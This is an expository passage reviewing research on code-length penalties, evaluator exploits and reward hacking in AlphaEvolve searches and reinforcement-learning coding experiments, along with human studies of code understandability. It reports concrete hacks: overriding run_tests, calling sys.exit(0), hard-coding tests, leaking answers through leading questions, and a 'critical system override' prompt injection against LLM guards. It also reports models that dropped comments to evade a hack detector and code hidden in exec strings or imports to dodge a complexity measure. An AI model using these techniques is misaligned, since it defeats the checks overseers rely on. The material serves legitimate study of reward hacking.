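The limit of ten parameters may explain as much. The smallest network Wang and colleagues tried has 192 weights in its recurrent connections alone. The comparison therefore shows that a program with few fitted numbers can equal a flexible network on this task, but it provides little evidence about the length of the code and no direct evidence about the simpler programs the researchers later interpreted.

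### The simplest program within a margin

For each data set, many programs on the front had similarly high scores on the unseen games but differed in complexity. Among the programs on the front that scored within 0.005 of the highest score on those games, Wang and colleagues chose the one with the lowest Halstead effort.

The margin is small compared with the programs' improvement over random guessing. The program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, and random guessing scores 0.333, so the rule reduced the improvement by at most about 3 per cent.

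Small losses add up over thousands of moves, though. If the score is a geometric mean of probabilities, a drop from 0.496 to 0.491 is a loss of about 0.015 bits per move, or some 660 bits over the 45,000 moves in the unseen games. Minimum description length would allow up to 660 bits of extra code, about 80 characters at eight bits each, to avoid that loss. The margin rule rejects the extra code even if it is only one short line. A designer who wants a legible summary may prefer that, but programs that score within 0.005 of each other can still be distinguishable on the data.

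The rule also uses the unseen games to choose a program, so the chosen program's score on them is slightly inflated. The bias is probably small, because the search never used those games and the rule only picks from the finished programs the search produced.

Even the simplest programs aren't short. The one for people takes about 55 printed lines, those for the two Gemini models about 75 each, and the one for GPT 5.1 about 130.

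### What the chosen programs revealed

All five programs learn how well each move has paid and keep a record of the opponent's behaviour. They differ in the size of that record:

| Player | Numbers in the record | What they track |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | How often the opponent plays each move |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | How often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 9 | How often each move follows each previous move |
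| GPT 5.1 | 27 | How often each move follows each pair of previous moves |

The larger records can help against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The bot plays all three equally often, so its overall frequencies don't predict its next move. A table of which move follows which does. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and found the bots' patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B got worse as its games went on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the better players won because they tracked their opponents in more detail.

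They describe the programs as hypotheses, not as accounts of what happens inside a person or a language model. Their own checks support some of the differences between programs more than others. When they refitted each program's parameters to the other players' games, the program for people predicted the language models significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people significantly worse than the program for people did. But the programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable. They scored the same on Gemini 2.5 Pro's games, so there is no reason, based on those games, to prefer a record of nine numbers to one of 27.

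As another check, a language model summarised each program on the fronts for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to see whether the same ideas recur. Nearly all the programs learned the values of moves, and most of those that fitted well also modelled the opponent, so the chosen programs were not oddities. But one language model wrote all the programs, working from earlier programs and a prompt that cast it as an expert in behavioural game theory, so the recurring ideas may partly reflect its tendencies.

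The printed code shows a flaw in the GPT 5.1 program that neither score would reveal: it defines a function called `update_opponent_patterns` but never calls it. Deleting the function would lower the Halstead effort without changing any prediction, so the "simplest" program is only the simplest that the search found. A simplification pass after the search, like the one Helmuth and colleagues tested, could have removed the unused function.

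The program for people counts a reward as a win only if it equals exactly 0.3, because the code uses payoffs divided by ten. If someone multiplied the payoffs by ten, the program would treat every win and loss as a tie. Wang and colleagues tested such a change on the Gemini 2.5 Flash program instead, and its score fell from 0.491 to 0.462.

A comment in the GPT OSS 120B program misleadingly describes a bonus for switching moves. The code compares the player's last two moves position by position. If the player went from rock to paper, it adds the bonus to both rock and paper but not to scissors, so a positive bonus encourages repeating paper as much as returning to rock. The program's clear names and comments make it easy to read but also easy to misread, and the paper's summary still lists a bias towards moves other than the current one.

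### Readable code around unreadable numbers

A program can also be short because the difficult part is in its fitted numbers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations.

The search started from an existing design called an attention probe, with the goal of reducing a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks. One of the designs it found outperformed the baseline probes, and the advantage persisted in more than 95 per cent of bootstrap (random) resamplings of the data. It took almost the same amount of compute to run as the researchers' best hand-designed probe.

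The evolved code describes only the probe's structure. One of the hand-designed probes, MultiMax, shows how little that can reveal. Its whole decision rule fits on one line:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is a processed version of the activations at token j, and each vₕ is a list of numbers learned in training. The probe finds the highest token score for each h and adds up those scores. An auditor can quickly understand the formula but still not know which requests will trigger the probe, because that depends on the learned numbers. The rock-paper-scissors programs are easier to interpret partly because they have at most ten such numbers, each with a name.

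The formula does help explain why probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Suppose 20 tokens in a prompt are suspicious and score 1, while the rest score 0. A probe that averages the scores gives 0.2 for a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.002 for one of 10,000. A probe that takes the maximum gives 1 for both. Switching from an average to a maximum barely changes the length of the code, so a length penalty would have little effect on the choice between them. Kramár and colleagues had used long prompts only in the final tests, because including them in the training and validation data would have made training more than ten times as expensive.

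### Exploits of the evaluator

The rock-paper-scissors task left little room for cheating because a candidate program has no access to the move it must predict and can return only three weights. Other AlphaEvolve evaluators were easier to exploit. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search found loopholes in the setup instead of solving the problem.

AlphaEvolve exploited its evaluator in the first problem the researchers tried. The goal was to find a function f that makes a certain integral as large as possible relative to the size of f, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and the search always ended up with a highly irregular function that took advantage of the estimation method.

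For example, an evaluator that samples a function at points 0.001 apart can't distinguish cos²(1000πx) from the constant 1, because the two agree at every sampled point. The true average of cos²(1000πx) is one half. The formula is short, so a length penalty would hardly discourage it.

The cheating was detectable because the scores exceeded 0.411, an upper bound that mathematicians had already proved. Without that proof, cheating that raised the scores less might have passed for a new record. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which the search had used to improve several related bounds.

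A similar thing happened on the problem of finding how few triangles a graph can have for a given density of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 weighted graphs, and the evaluator plotted each as a point, with edge density on one axis and triangle density on the other. It joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But parts of the true boundary bulge upwards, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it, through combinations that no graph can achieve. The search spaced its points so that these lines cut off as much area as possible.

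Here too, a known answer revealed the exploit, because the area came out smaller than the proven optimum. Reading the code would have been a less direct way to find it, since each graph in the solution was valid and only the spacing was suspicious. A length penalty couldn't have helped, because badly spaced points take no more code than well-spaced ones. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with lines that provably never pass below the true boundary, and the search then converged on the correct curve.

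They also built in protections from the start. In the search for cylinders that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie within a fixed cube, because a program could otherwise use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors. For a problem about polygons, they divided a vertex's error by the square of the shortest side, so that pushing points together would not count as progress.

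*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) reports an exploit that is about as short as possible. Algebraic geometers remove singular points, such as places where a curve crosses itself, by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the repetition ends, they look for a ranking function, which assigns each stage a value that decreases as the process continues. If the values come from a set in which they can't decrease forever, the process has to stop.

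In the first few runs, some evolved functions cheated by using signals that depended on time, such as the number of exceptional divisors, which are by-products of earlier blow-ups. A function that returns minus this number decreases whenever the number rises, whatever the singularity. This doesn't prove termination, because the function could decrease forever. But the function needs only a few tokens, so a length penalty would rank it above any genuine ranking function.

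Bérczi then restricted the function's input to a fixed list of numerical properties of the current singularity, so it now has no access to the history of the run. A test also checks that identical inputs give identical outputs. The test alone would not have been enough, because a function that reads a counter as one of its inputs would pass it.

The later functions had no violations on a benchmark of 71 singularities. One of them had two components and took continuous values. Such a function can decrease forever without reaching zero, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so Bérczi moved to a version with five components and discrete values. This version was explicit enough for him to state a conjecture about its structure and then find a counterexample. He extended the benchmark to 100 deliberately difficult cases, and a new search found a function that passed them all. Legibility was useful here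 because a mathematician worked on the result. The problem had not shown up in the 71 original cases, and the Occam bound gives no guarantee for hand-picked cases.

Bérczi also logged violations and plotted how the rank changed from step to step. These records made it possible to notice when a perfect score came from weak tests or faulty scoring.

### A hack written in English

Some evolved programs contain prompts, so a reader can understand their tricks without knowing how to program. Georgiev and colleagues tried two games in which the evolved code could send questions to a cheap language model.

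In the first game, the code had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It gained 1,000 units for each correct answer, and lost 1 unit each time it evaluated the function at a point and 10 each time it asked a simple question of a model that had access to the function. The early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones used wording that made the model mention the function in its reply, and the best programs just got the model to mention it as quickly as possible.

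Anyone reading the replies could spot the leak. A length penalty would probably encourage it, because one leading question can replace several legitimate questions and the code that interprets their answers. Georgiev and colleagues closed the loophole by treating every reply other than "no" as "yes". Programs that could ask questions still outperformed those that couldn't, but the cheap model often answered incorrectly, so the results were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

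The second game was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. The search found a perfect strategy within minutes, based on asking a guard what he would say if asked about the $110. Even the liar's answer to this question is reliable, because he has to lie about his own lie.

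However, cheap language models played the guards, and nested questions confused them, so the perfect strategy earned only $83 on average over the 36 possible arrangements. The search tried other wordings and then began to manipulate the guards. A note generated during the search explicitly proposed "prompt injection", inserting instructions that override a model's original ones. The table shows how average earnings rose.

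| First question | Words | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Nested question | 18 | $83 |
| Nested question, reworded | 20 | $93 |
| Nested question with an introduction | 35 | $94 |
| Request for an "objective fact-check" | 18 | $96 |
| Request to answer as the truthful guard | 17 | $98 |
| Claim of a system error that requires a truthful answer | 25 | $103 |
| Claim of a "critical system override" that suspends all the rules | 62 | $110 |

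The winning prompt is the longest, so a large enough length penalty displaces it. With a penalty of more than about $0.19 per word, the claim of a system error ranks first, and above about $0.63, the request to answer as the truthful guard does. No penalty puts the original nested question first, because that request is one word shorter than the question and earns $15 more.

The hack is easy to read, but the search still selected it because the evaluator scored only dollars earned. If the guards had been ordinary code that followed the three rules exactly, claims about system errors would have had no effect, and the 18-word question would have earned the full $110.

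## Experiments with length penalties in reinforcement learning

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve an archive of programs and leave the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, an evaluator scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a hack earns reward, the model becomes more likely to use it on other problems too.

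Many language models write out their reasoning before they write the program, and a length penalty can apply to the reasoning, the program or both. A penalty on the program's length shortens what an auditor has to read. Developers usually penalize long reasoning to save computation, and that penalty doesn't limit the length of the program.

### Why a small penalty can have a large effect

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four programs, and the penalty is 0.003 points per 100 characters.

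| Characters | Reward if all fail | Relative score | Reward if only the longest passes | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.003 | +1.34 | −0.003 | −0.57 |
| 200 | −0.006 | +0.45 | −0.006 | −0.58 |
| 300 | −0.009 | −0.45 | −0.009 | −0.58 |
| 400 | −0.012 | −1.34 | 0.988 | +1.73 |

The penalty hardly matters if one of the four programs passes, but if all four fail, length alone determines their relative scores. Those scores would be the same with a penalty a hundred times larger. On problems that are too hard for the model, even a tiny penalty therefore trains it to write shorter failing programs, the shortest of which is an empty file.

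The same thing happens when all four pass. If three are honest and the fourth is a short exploit, the exploit gets the highest relative score however small λ is. A designer can avoid this amplification by not dividing by the standard deviation, but the exploit still scores highest.

### A fixed penalty on code

A direct test of a code-length penalty would train the same model at several penalty weights, including zero, and count the hacks at each weight. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included such a penalty in one experiment but kept its weight fixed. The experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on short Python exercises. The prompt showed one test, and the evaluator kept the others hidden. A program earned 1 point for passing the visible test and lost 0.003 points per 100 characters.

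After 120 training steps, seven of ten runs were hacking. Their programs passed the visible test on at least 90 per cent of problems but passed every test on fewer than 2 per cent. Two other runs had collapsed and passed nothing. The tenth counted as honest only because it rarely passed even the visible test.

With one visible test, a program can pass by returning one constant, which is usually shorter than solving the problem. In the shop example, special-casing also beat the honest function until there were five tests. The length penalty therefore probably favoured the hack here, though only slightly, since a 500-character program loses 0.015 points. The two collapsed runs are consistent with the model learning to write shorter programs that fail, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

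Ten more runs kept the length penalty and added a penalty based on a detector of dishonest answers. Only two hacked, one collapsed, and seven counted as honest. The average share of problems on which the program passed every test rose from about 1 per cent to 28.5 per cent. All twenty runs had the same length penalty, so the comparison shows the effect of the detector. Nobody knows how many runs would have hacked without the length penalty.

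*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hack that a code-length penalty would probably not stop. A language model reads a programming problem in plain English, writes tests for it, and then writes a program that has to pass those tests. It earns reward for writing valid and correct tests, but not for how well they cover the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. Its measured reward rose while its score on good, hidden tests stayed low.

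In the shop example, the model could choose test lists that all have a longest streak of 2. Every test would be right, but the program `return 2` would pass them all. A length penalty would strengthen the incentive to do this, because the easy tests allow a much shorter program.

MONA, the method the paper is named after, breaks the link between the two steps. It rewards the model's test-writing only for the tests themselves and for how useful an overseer thinks they will be, so the model gains nothing from making its later job easier. Over ten runs with each method, MONA's models earned a lower measured reward but did much better on the hidden tests. The experiment is only suggestive about length penalties, because it compares two training methods rather than different penalties. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that MONA can't stop single-step hacks, such as ending the program before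 the tests run.

### When the hack is padding

A length penalty works best when cheating makes the answer longer. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions people express in videos. The scoring ignored synonyms, so extra words did not lower the score and might match a correct label. The model learned to produce long, repetitive lists.

The researchers tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward by a factor. The factor is 1 if the answer has no more emotion words than the reference answer. If the reference has y words and the model gives a longer list of m words, the factors are as follows.

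| Penalty | Factor | Factor for 6 words when the reference has 3 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 1 / (m − y + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |
| Middle | y / m | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| Loosest | log y / log m | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |

All three penalties stopped the padding, but they lowered the score by between 0.34 and 0.79 points. Part of that drop may not be a real loss, because padding raises the score. The strictest penalty also degraded the reward during training, so Lian and colleagues prefer the other two. The loosest penalty becomes the strictest of the three when the reference has only one word, because log y is then zero and any longer answer earns nothing.

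These penalties count emotion words, but two features of their design would be useful for code. A wrong answer gets zero reward at any length, so the model gains nothing by shortening its failures. An answer also gets no extra reward for being shorter than the reference. A designer could apply the same rule to programs by setting a generous allowance and multiplying the reward by a factor below 1 only when a program exceeds it. This would still discourage long lists of special cases, and an exploit that fits within the allowance would score the same as an honest program, not higher.

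### When the hack is short

Coding environments often allow much shorter hacks. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The evaluator called a function named `run_tests()`, which the model could replace by defining its own. The prompt included the function's name but no suggestion to replace it.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every run, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, 79 per cent of answers in the evaluation were hacks, even though the evaluation varied the function's name. Another 14 per cent solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway.

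The reward didn't include a length penalty, and adding one would probably make the hacking worse. `def run_tests(): pass` has 21 characters and replaces every test. Once an answer includes it, a correct solution adds length but no reward. A penalty would therefore push the 14 per cent of answers that contained both the hack and a correct solution towards the hack alone. Some runs moved in that direction without a penalty.

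Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an environment of 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a program that solves the problem correctly fails. The model can special-case the tests by hard-coding the expected answers, or use a general exploit by calling `sys.exit(0)` before the tests run. The prompt hints at both hacks. In runs where the model learned to hack, the hack rate was close to 100 per cent by the end.

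Jose and Stastny studied whether such training makes models misbehave elsewhere, but their environment would also suit an experiment on length. The exit takes 22 characters, including its import, while hard-coding takes more characters for each additional test. A length penalty should therefore move the model from hard-coding to the exit without reducing the total number of hacks. Repeating the experiment with correct tests would show whether the penalty also affects the choice between hacking and solving the problem.

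Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence on how the two kinds of hack differ in length. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competition problems, in some of which the model could edit the visible tests. For each problem, they compared the length of the model's final message in cheating and honest attempts. When the model could edit the tests, nearly all its cheating was test editing, and the message was longer in a cheating attempt than in an honest one about 22 per cent of the time. When it couldn't, it cheated by hard-coding or special-casing, and the message was longer in the cheating attempt about 58 per cent of the time.

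These lengths cover the whole final message, so they only roughly indicate the length of the program. They still suggest that a length penalty would encourage test editing and do little against hard-coding when there are few visible tests. The prompts told the model to pass "by any means necessary", which affected how often it hard-coded. Without that instruction, shortcuts on read-only tests fell from about 22 to 0.9 per cent, but test editing didn't become rarer. The model seems to have edited tests mainly because it was able to.

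### Penalties on reasoning

Exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use this to detect hacks in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* Their method, TRACE, cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately. A hacking model can often earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, even if it goes on to write a long and plausible explanation, whereas an honest model usually needs most of its reasoning first.

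The researchers tested this by training models on tasks with planted loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In one coding environment, the evaluator accepted any program containing the word `else`. TRACE detected hacks much better than a larger language model that read the reasoning. Reasoning length did not distinguish hacking models from honest ones, because it changed in similar ways in both.

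Wang and colleagues didn't train with a length penalty, but their result suggests what one might do. Suppose an honest solution needs 800 tokens of reasoning, a hack needs 50, and the penalty is 0.0001 points per token. The honest solution would score 0.92 and the hack 0.995, whereas without the penalty both would score 1. The penalty would also discourage the hacking model from writing a long cover story, which could make its hacks easier to notice or leave no reasoning to inspect. Even without a length penalty, the smallest model stopped writing any reasoning in the environment that accepted `else`, so neither TRACE nor the reading model could be applied.

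A 2026 experiment found that penalizing length can make the remaining reasoning more informative. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B and a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A wrong answer earned zero, and a correct one earned

1 − α × σ(z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is longer than the average correct answer to the same problem, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89. The length includes both the reasoning and the final answer.

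The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. They looked only at cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and counted the reasoning as faithful if it said that the answer depended on the hint. Models whose reasoning had shrunk more on mathematics problems gave faithful reasoning more often on these questions. Shorter reasoning tended to be more faithful even before training, but this tendency accounted for only about 41 per cent of the increase in faithfulness under the strongest penalty. The researchers couldn't explain the rest.

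Earlier work had reported the opposite, apparently because it counted any mention of the hint as faithful, even when the model mentioned the professor's opinion, said it would think for itself, and then gave the professor's answer. The two results therefore don't directly conflict. But the newer experiment trained models on mathematics problems without a planted loophole, so it shows how openly they admitted using a hint, not whether the penalty made them hack more often.

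The same models also took more shortcuts. In one task, they had to find a single spelling mistake in a text of about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy fell from 94 to 84 per cent, and in half of the wrong answers the model had checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. In another task, the model had to move a method out of a Python class and return all the code. The most heavily penalized version often moved the method correctly but left out the methods that came after it in the class. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed editing, the model included the later methods again.

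That last result is close to what a code-length penalty would produce, because the penalty in that experiment also counted the code. The model saved tokens by dropping working code it had only been asked to copy. Its reasoning didn't mention the omission, so someone reading it wouldn't have noticed. GenProg's patches similarly deleted features that no test checked.

### Penalizing detected hacks

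If the aim is to stop hacking, a designer can penalize signs of hacking instead of length. The main experiments of Jiang and colleagues use the reward

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is a detector's score between 0 and 1. Without the penalty, more than 80 per cent of the passing programs cheated. The researchers compared several detectors with λ = 10, on problems whose tests the model couldn't edit.

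| What the detector reads | Cheating among passing programs, steps 20–120 | Honest passes per attempt | Cheating, steps 140–240 | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations while the model writes code | 1.5% | 30.8% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| Activations after the question "Did you respond truthfully?" | 3.9% | 32.8% | 1.1% | 29.3% |
| 22 features of the code and tests | 2.5% | 34.8% | 1.2% | 33.3% |
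| 7 features of the code | 10.5% | 30.2% | 4.7% | 32.4% |
| Words and pairs of words | 4.7% | 29.0% | 19.8% | 14.6% |

The first detector averages the eight highest token scores, a version of the MultiMax rule that Kramár and colleagues used in their probes. It gave the lowest rate of cheating. The detector with 22 features did nearly as well and kept more honest passes, although it reads only the finished files. Its features include the share of the visible tests' inputs and answers that appear in the code, the number of branches, and the program's length, so it can penalize a copied answer more heavily than other lines. "Honest" doesn't mean correct, since many of the honest programs failed hidden tests.

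The last detector failed because the model learned to avoid the words the detector looked for. In the attempts held out for testing the detectors, 93 per cent of the cheating programs on read-only tests described the shortcut in a comment. Once such comments reduced the reward, the model largely stopped writing them but kept cheating. The detector then gave 339 of 344 cheating programs a score below 0.5. A penalty on characters would also encourage the model to remove such comments, even if nobody were looking for them.

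The penalty also has to be large enough. A cheating program that passes earns 1 − λψ₁, and an attempt that fails earns −λψ₂, where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are their detector scores. Cheating is worse than failing only if

λ > 1 / (ψ₁ − ψ₂)

In one set of runs with λ = 0.5, the detector's average score was 0.88 for cheating programs and 0.16 for failing ones. Cheating therefore still earned 0.56 points while failing lost 0.08, and λ would have had to exceed about 1.4 to make cheating worse than failing. Some of the tests in those runs were deliberately wrong, so cheating was often the only way to pass, and 81 per cent of passing programs cheated. A large λ fixes this because the detector gives cheating programs higher scores. Raising λ on a length penalty favours the hack if it is shorter, as with the earlier exit program.

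A large λ is risky if the detector also gives honest programs high scores. An earlier version of the detector that uses a question about truthfulness, trained on less complete labels, did this. Late in the first 120 steps, its penalty on honest passing programs averaged 1.99 points, twice what they earned for passing. The average penalty was 0.05 points with a detector that read activations while the model wrote code. When the researchers continued ten pairs of runs to step 360, the model trained against the faulty detector submitted no program in 90 per cent of attempts on new problems and passed honestly in only 2 per cent. The model trained against the other detector passed honestly in 22 per cent of attempts.

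The faulty detector had in effect become a penalty on submitting code. Retraining it on complete labels prevented the collapse. A length penalty also penalizes submitting code, by design, because even a program that doesn't game the reward has some length.

The LeetCode experiment also shows the harm that detection errors can do. A penalty based on a perfect detector eliminated hacking and improved the model's coding. When the researchers deliberately made the detector wrong 10 per cent of the time, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hack rate was 15 per cent. When the detector was wrong 30 per cent of the time, the model also learned less about coding, probably because the penalty fell on so many honest programs.

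### Gaming the complexity measure

The model that stopped writing comments lowered its penalty without changing its behaviour. A complexity measure is open to the same kind of gaming, and language models already know many ways to write less code that does just as much. For example, the loop in the ten-line shop function could become:

```python
for x in xs:
    run = (run + 1) * (x > 0)
    best = max(best, run)
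```

Each new line removes an `if` and so lowers the cyclomatic complexity by 1, from 4 to 2 in total. Using `max` arguably makes the code clearer, but the line above it relies on Python treating a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so a reader has to work out that multiplying by `(x > 0)` resets the streak.

A search can go further and put the whole function into one expression:

```python
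longest_run = lambda xs: max(map(len, "".join("01"[x > 0] for x in xs).split("0")))
```

This code turns the list into a string of ones and zeros, splits it at the zeros, and returns the length of the longest piece. It gives the right answer for every list of numbers, but it is so dense that it can confuse readers.

Other tricks move the logic to where the penalty doesn't count it. Python's `exec` function runs a string as code, so a search can put the original ten lines inside a string, which counts as one token. It can also store them in a file or import them from a library. The table shows how this affects three of the measures.

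| Version | Characters | Tokens | Cyclomatic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-line function | 196 | 41 | 4 |
| One dense expression | 83 | 33 | 2 |
| Ten-line function in a string passed to `exec` | 208 | 4 | 1 |
| `exec(open("p").read())` | 22 | 11 | 1 |
| `from streaks import longest_run` | 31 | 4 | 1 |

The string scores well on tokens and branches but not on characters. The last two versions score well on everything because the function is in another file. In every version except the dense one, the auditor still has to check the same ten lines, and has to find them first.

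A designer can close some of these gaps by counting every file and string that the search can write and by forbidding `exec`. Libraries are harder to deal with because importing a well-tested function often makes a program easier to audit, and counting all of the library's code would discourage this. As with saved helper functions, one solution is to exempt only libraries approved before the search begins.

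Calls to outside services, such as the earlier `ask_model(xs)`, need a stricter rule because the designer can't count code that the service's owner keeps private. The owner can also change the service after the audit, which can change the program's behaviour without changing the line the auditor approved.

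## Studies of people who read, check or game simple models

A penalty on characters, branches or operators makes a program easier to audit only if readers struggle more as those counts rise. Software engineers have tested this by timing programmers as they read code and asking them questions about it.

### Do code metrics predict understanding?

In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) gave 50 students and 13 professional developers up to eight Java methods (functions) each to read. The 50 methods came from ten popular programs. Readers could look things up online. If a reader claimed to understand a method, the study's website hid it and asked what a name in it meant, what a call to another part of the program was for, and what a call to an outside component was for.

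The researchers compared 444 such evaluations with 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, line count, documentation quality and the reader's experience. Of the 73 metrics left after they removed near-duplicates, 51 had no correlation with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlation for any single metric was about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. Statistical models that combined metrics did better, with correlations of up to 0.37 with the share of correct answers, but their predictions were still typically off by about one answer in three.

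Understanding depends heavily on the reader. Understanding scores varied slightly more between readers of the same method than between methods read by the same person. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of four short lines of well-named code that fetch a browser cookie. They would score well on every readability metric, but a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call might fail or return nothing.

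All the methods in the study had between 30 and 70 lines, excluding blanks and comments, so its results can't show how much harder a 1,000-line program is to understand than a 50-line one. They do suggest that removing a few more branches from a program that is already short won't reliably help its readers.

Readers often overestimated their own understanding, which is a more worrying result for an auditor. They claimed to understand the method in about 69 per cent of evaluations. In about 20 per cent of all evaluations, they made this claim and then got at least two of the three questions wrong. Roughly three in ten claims of understanding were therefore mistaken, and no metric had a correlation above 0.11 with these mistakes.

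The researchers also interviewed five developers about four of the methods. All five understood the easiest one, which contained many nearly identical lines. One developer said repetition and alignment help readers skip what they don't need to read. Another found the repetition inelegant but didn't think it made the method harder to understand. A length penalty would favor programs without such repetition.

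### Time, mistakes and nesting

A newer metric, cognitive complexity, gets better results. SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced it in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. It adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, and another point for each level of nesting around that break. A program with 25 `if`s in a row and one with 25 `if`s nested inside one another both have a cyclomatic complexity of 26, but the first has a cognitive complexity of 25 and the second 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325.

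In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020), Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner collected data from ten earlier experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. They calculated the Cognitive Complexity of each piece and combined the correlations between these scores and the experiments' measures of understandability.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Pieces of code | Combined correlation | Range |
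|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Readers' ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

People took longer over code with higher cognitive complexity, but they didn't consistently make more mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensate for difficult code by spending more time on it. If so, a penalty on nesting would mainly save auditors time and prevent errors only when auditors are in a hurry.

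The correlation of 0.54 can't be compared directly with the much weaker ones Scalabrino and colleagues found. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the results of everyone who read the same piece of code, which removes most of the variation between readers. Their result describes an average reader, and a particular auditor may differ a great deal. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) also points out that the analysis didn't compare cognitive complexity with other metrics, so it doesn't show that cognitive complexity is better than a simple line count.

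There is less evidence about Halstead's measures, one of which served as the penalty in the rock-paper-scissors study. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment in which 16 students worked out the output of 12 pieces of Java. The students showed signs of greater concentration on code with higher Halstead values, while line count had the weakest relationship of the metrics tested. These results are only suggestive because the experiment used so few pieces of code.

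How well complexity metrics predict comprehension also depends on the task. In an exam taken by 93 programming students, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated with how well students traced code to its output, but not with how well they explained its purpose in plain English. An auditor has to do both, because a program such as `return 2` is trivial to trace and the hard part is noticing that it doesn't do its job.

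### Short patterns that readers misjudge

Some very short pieces of code regularly mislead programmers. In C, the line `y = x++` copies the old value of `x` into `y` and then adds one to `x`. A reader can easily assume that `y` gets the new value. Writing `y = x; x = x + 1` makes the order clear but takes nine tokens instead of four, so a length penalty favours the confusing version.

Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, use the term "atoms of confusion" for small code patterns that people misread. They took candidates from code already known to be confusing. According to *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), this included winning entries from a contest for writing obscure C programs. The experiment used 63 pairs of programs, each about four lines long. One program in each pair contained a suspected atom, and the other did the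 same thing more plainly. Each of the 73 participants saw 84 of the 126 programs and wrote down what they thought each would print. For 15 of the 19 suspected atoms, people made significantly more mistakes on the programs that contained the atom.

Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the experiment in Java with 132 computer science students. For seven of the 14 patterns, students were between 2.7 and 56 times as likely to make mistakes when the code contained the pattern. When they could compare the two versions, they judged the terse one more confusing or less readable for ten of the patterns.

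The confirmed patterns include implicit type conversion, where a language automatically treats one kind of value as another. The shortened shop function uses it in `run = (run + 1) * (x > 0)`, so the edit that lowered the cyclomatic complexity also introduced a pattern that people misread.

These patterns are also common in ordinary software. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) examined 14 popular C and C++ projects and found one about every 23 lines, with a strong correlation between the patterns and bug fixes. Language models learn from code like this, so a search that uses a language model will probably produce such patterns even without a penalty, though a penalty may make them more common. Programmers are 1.13 times as likely to comment on these patterns as on other code, according to *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, and a penalty on characters would favor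 deleting those comments.

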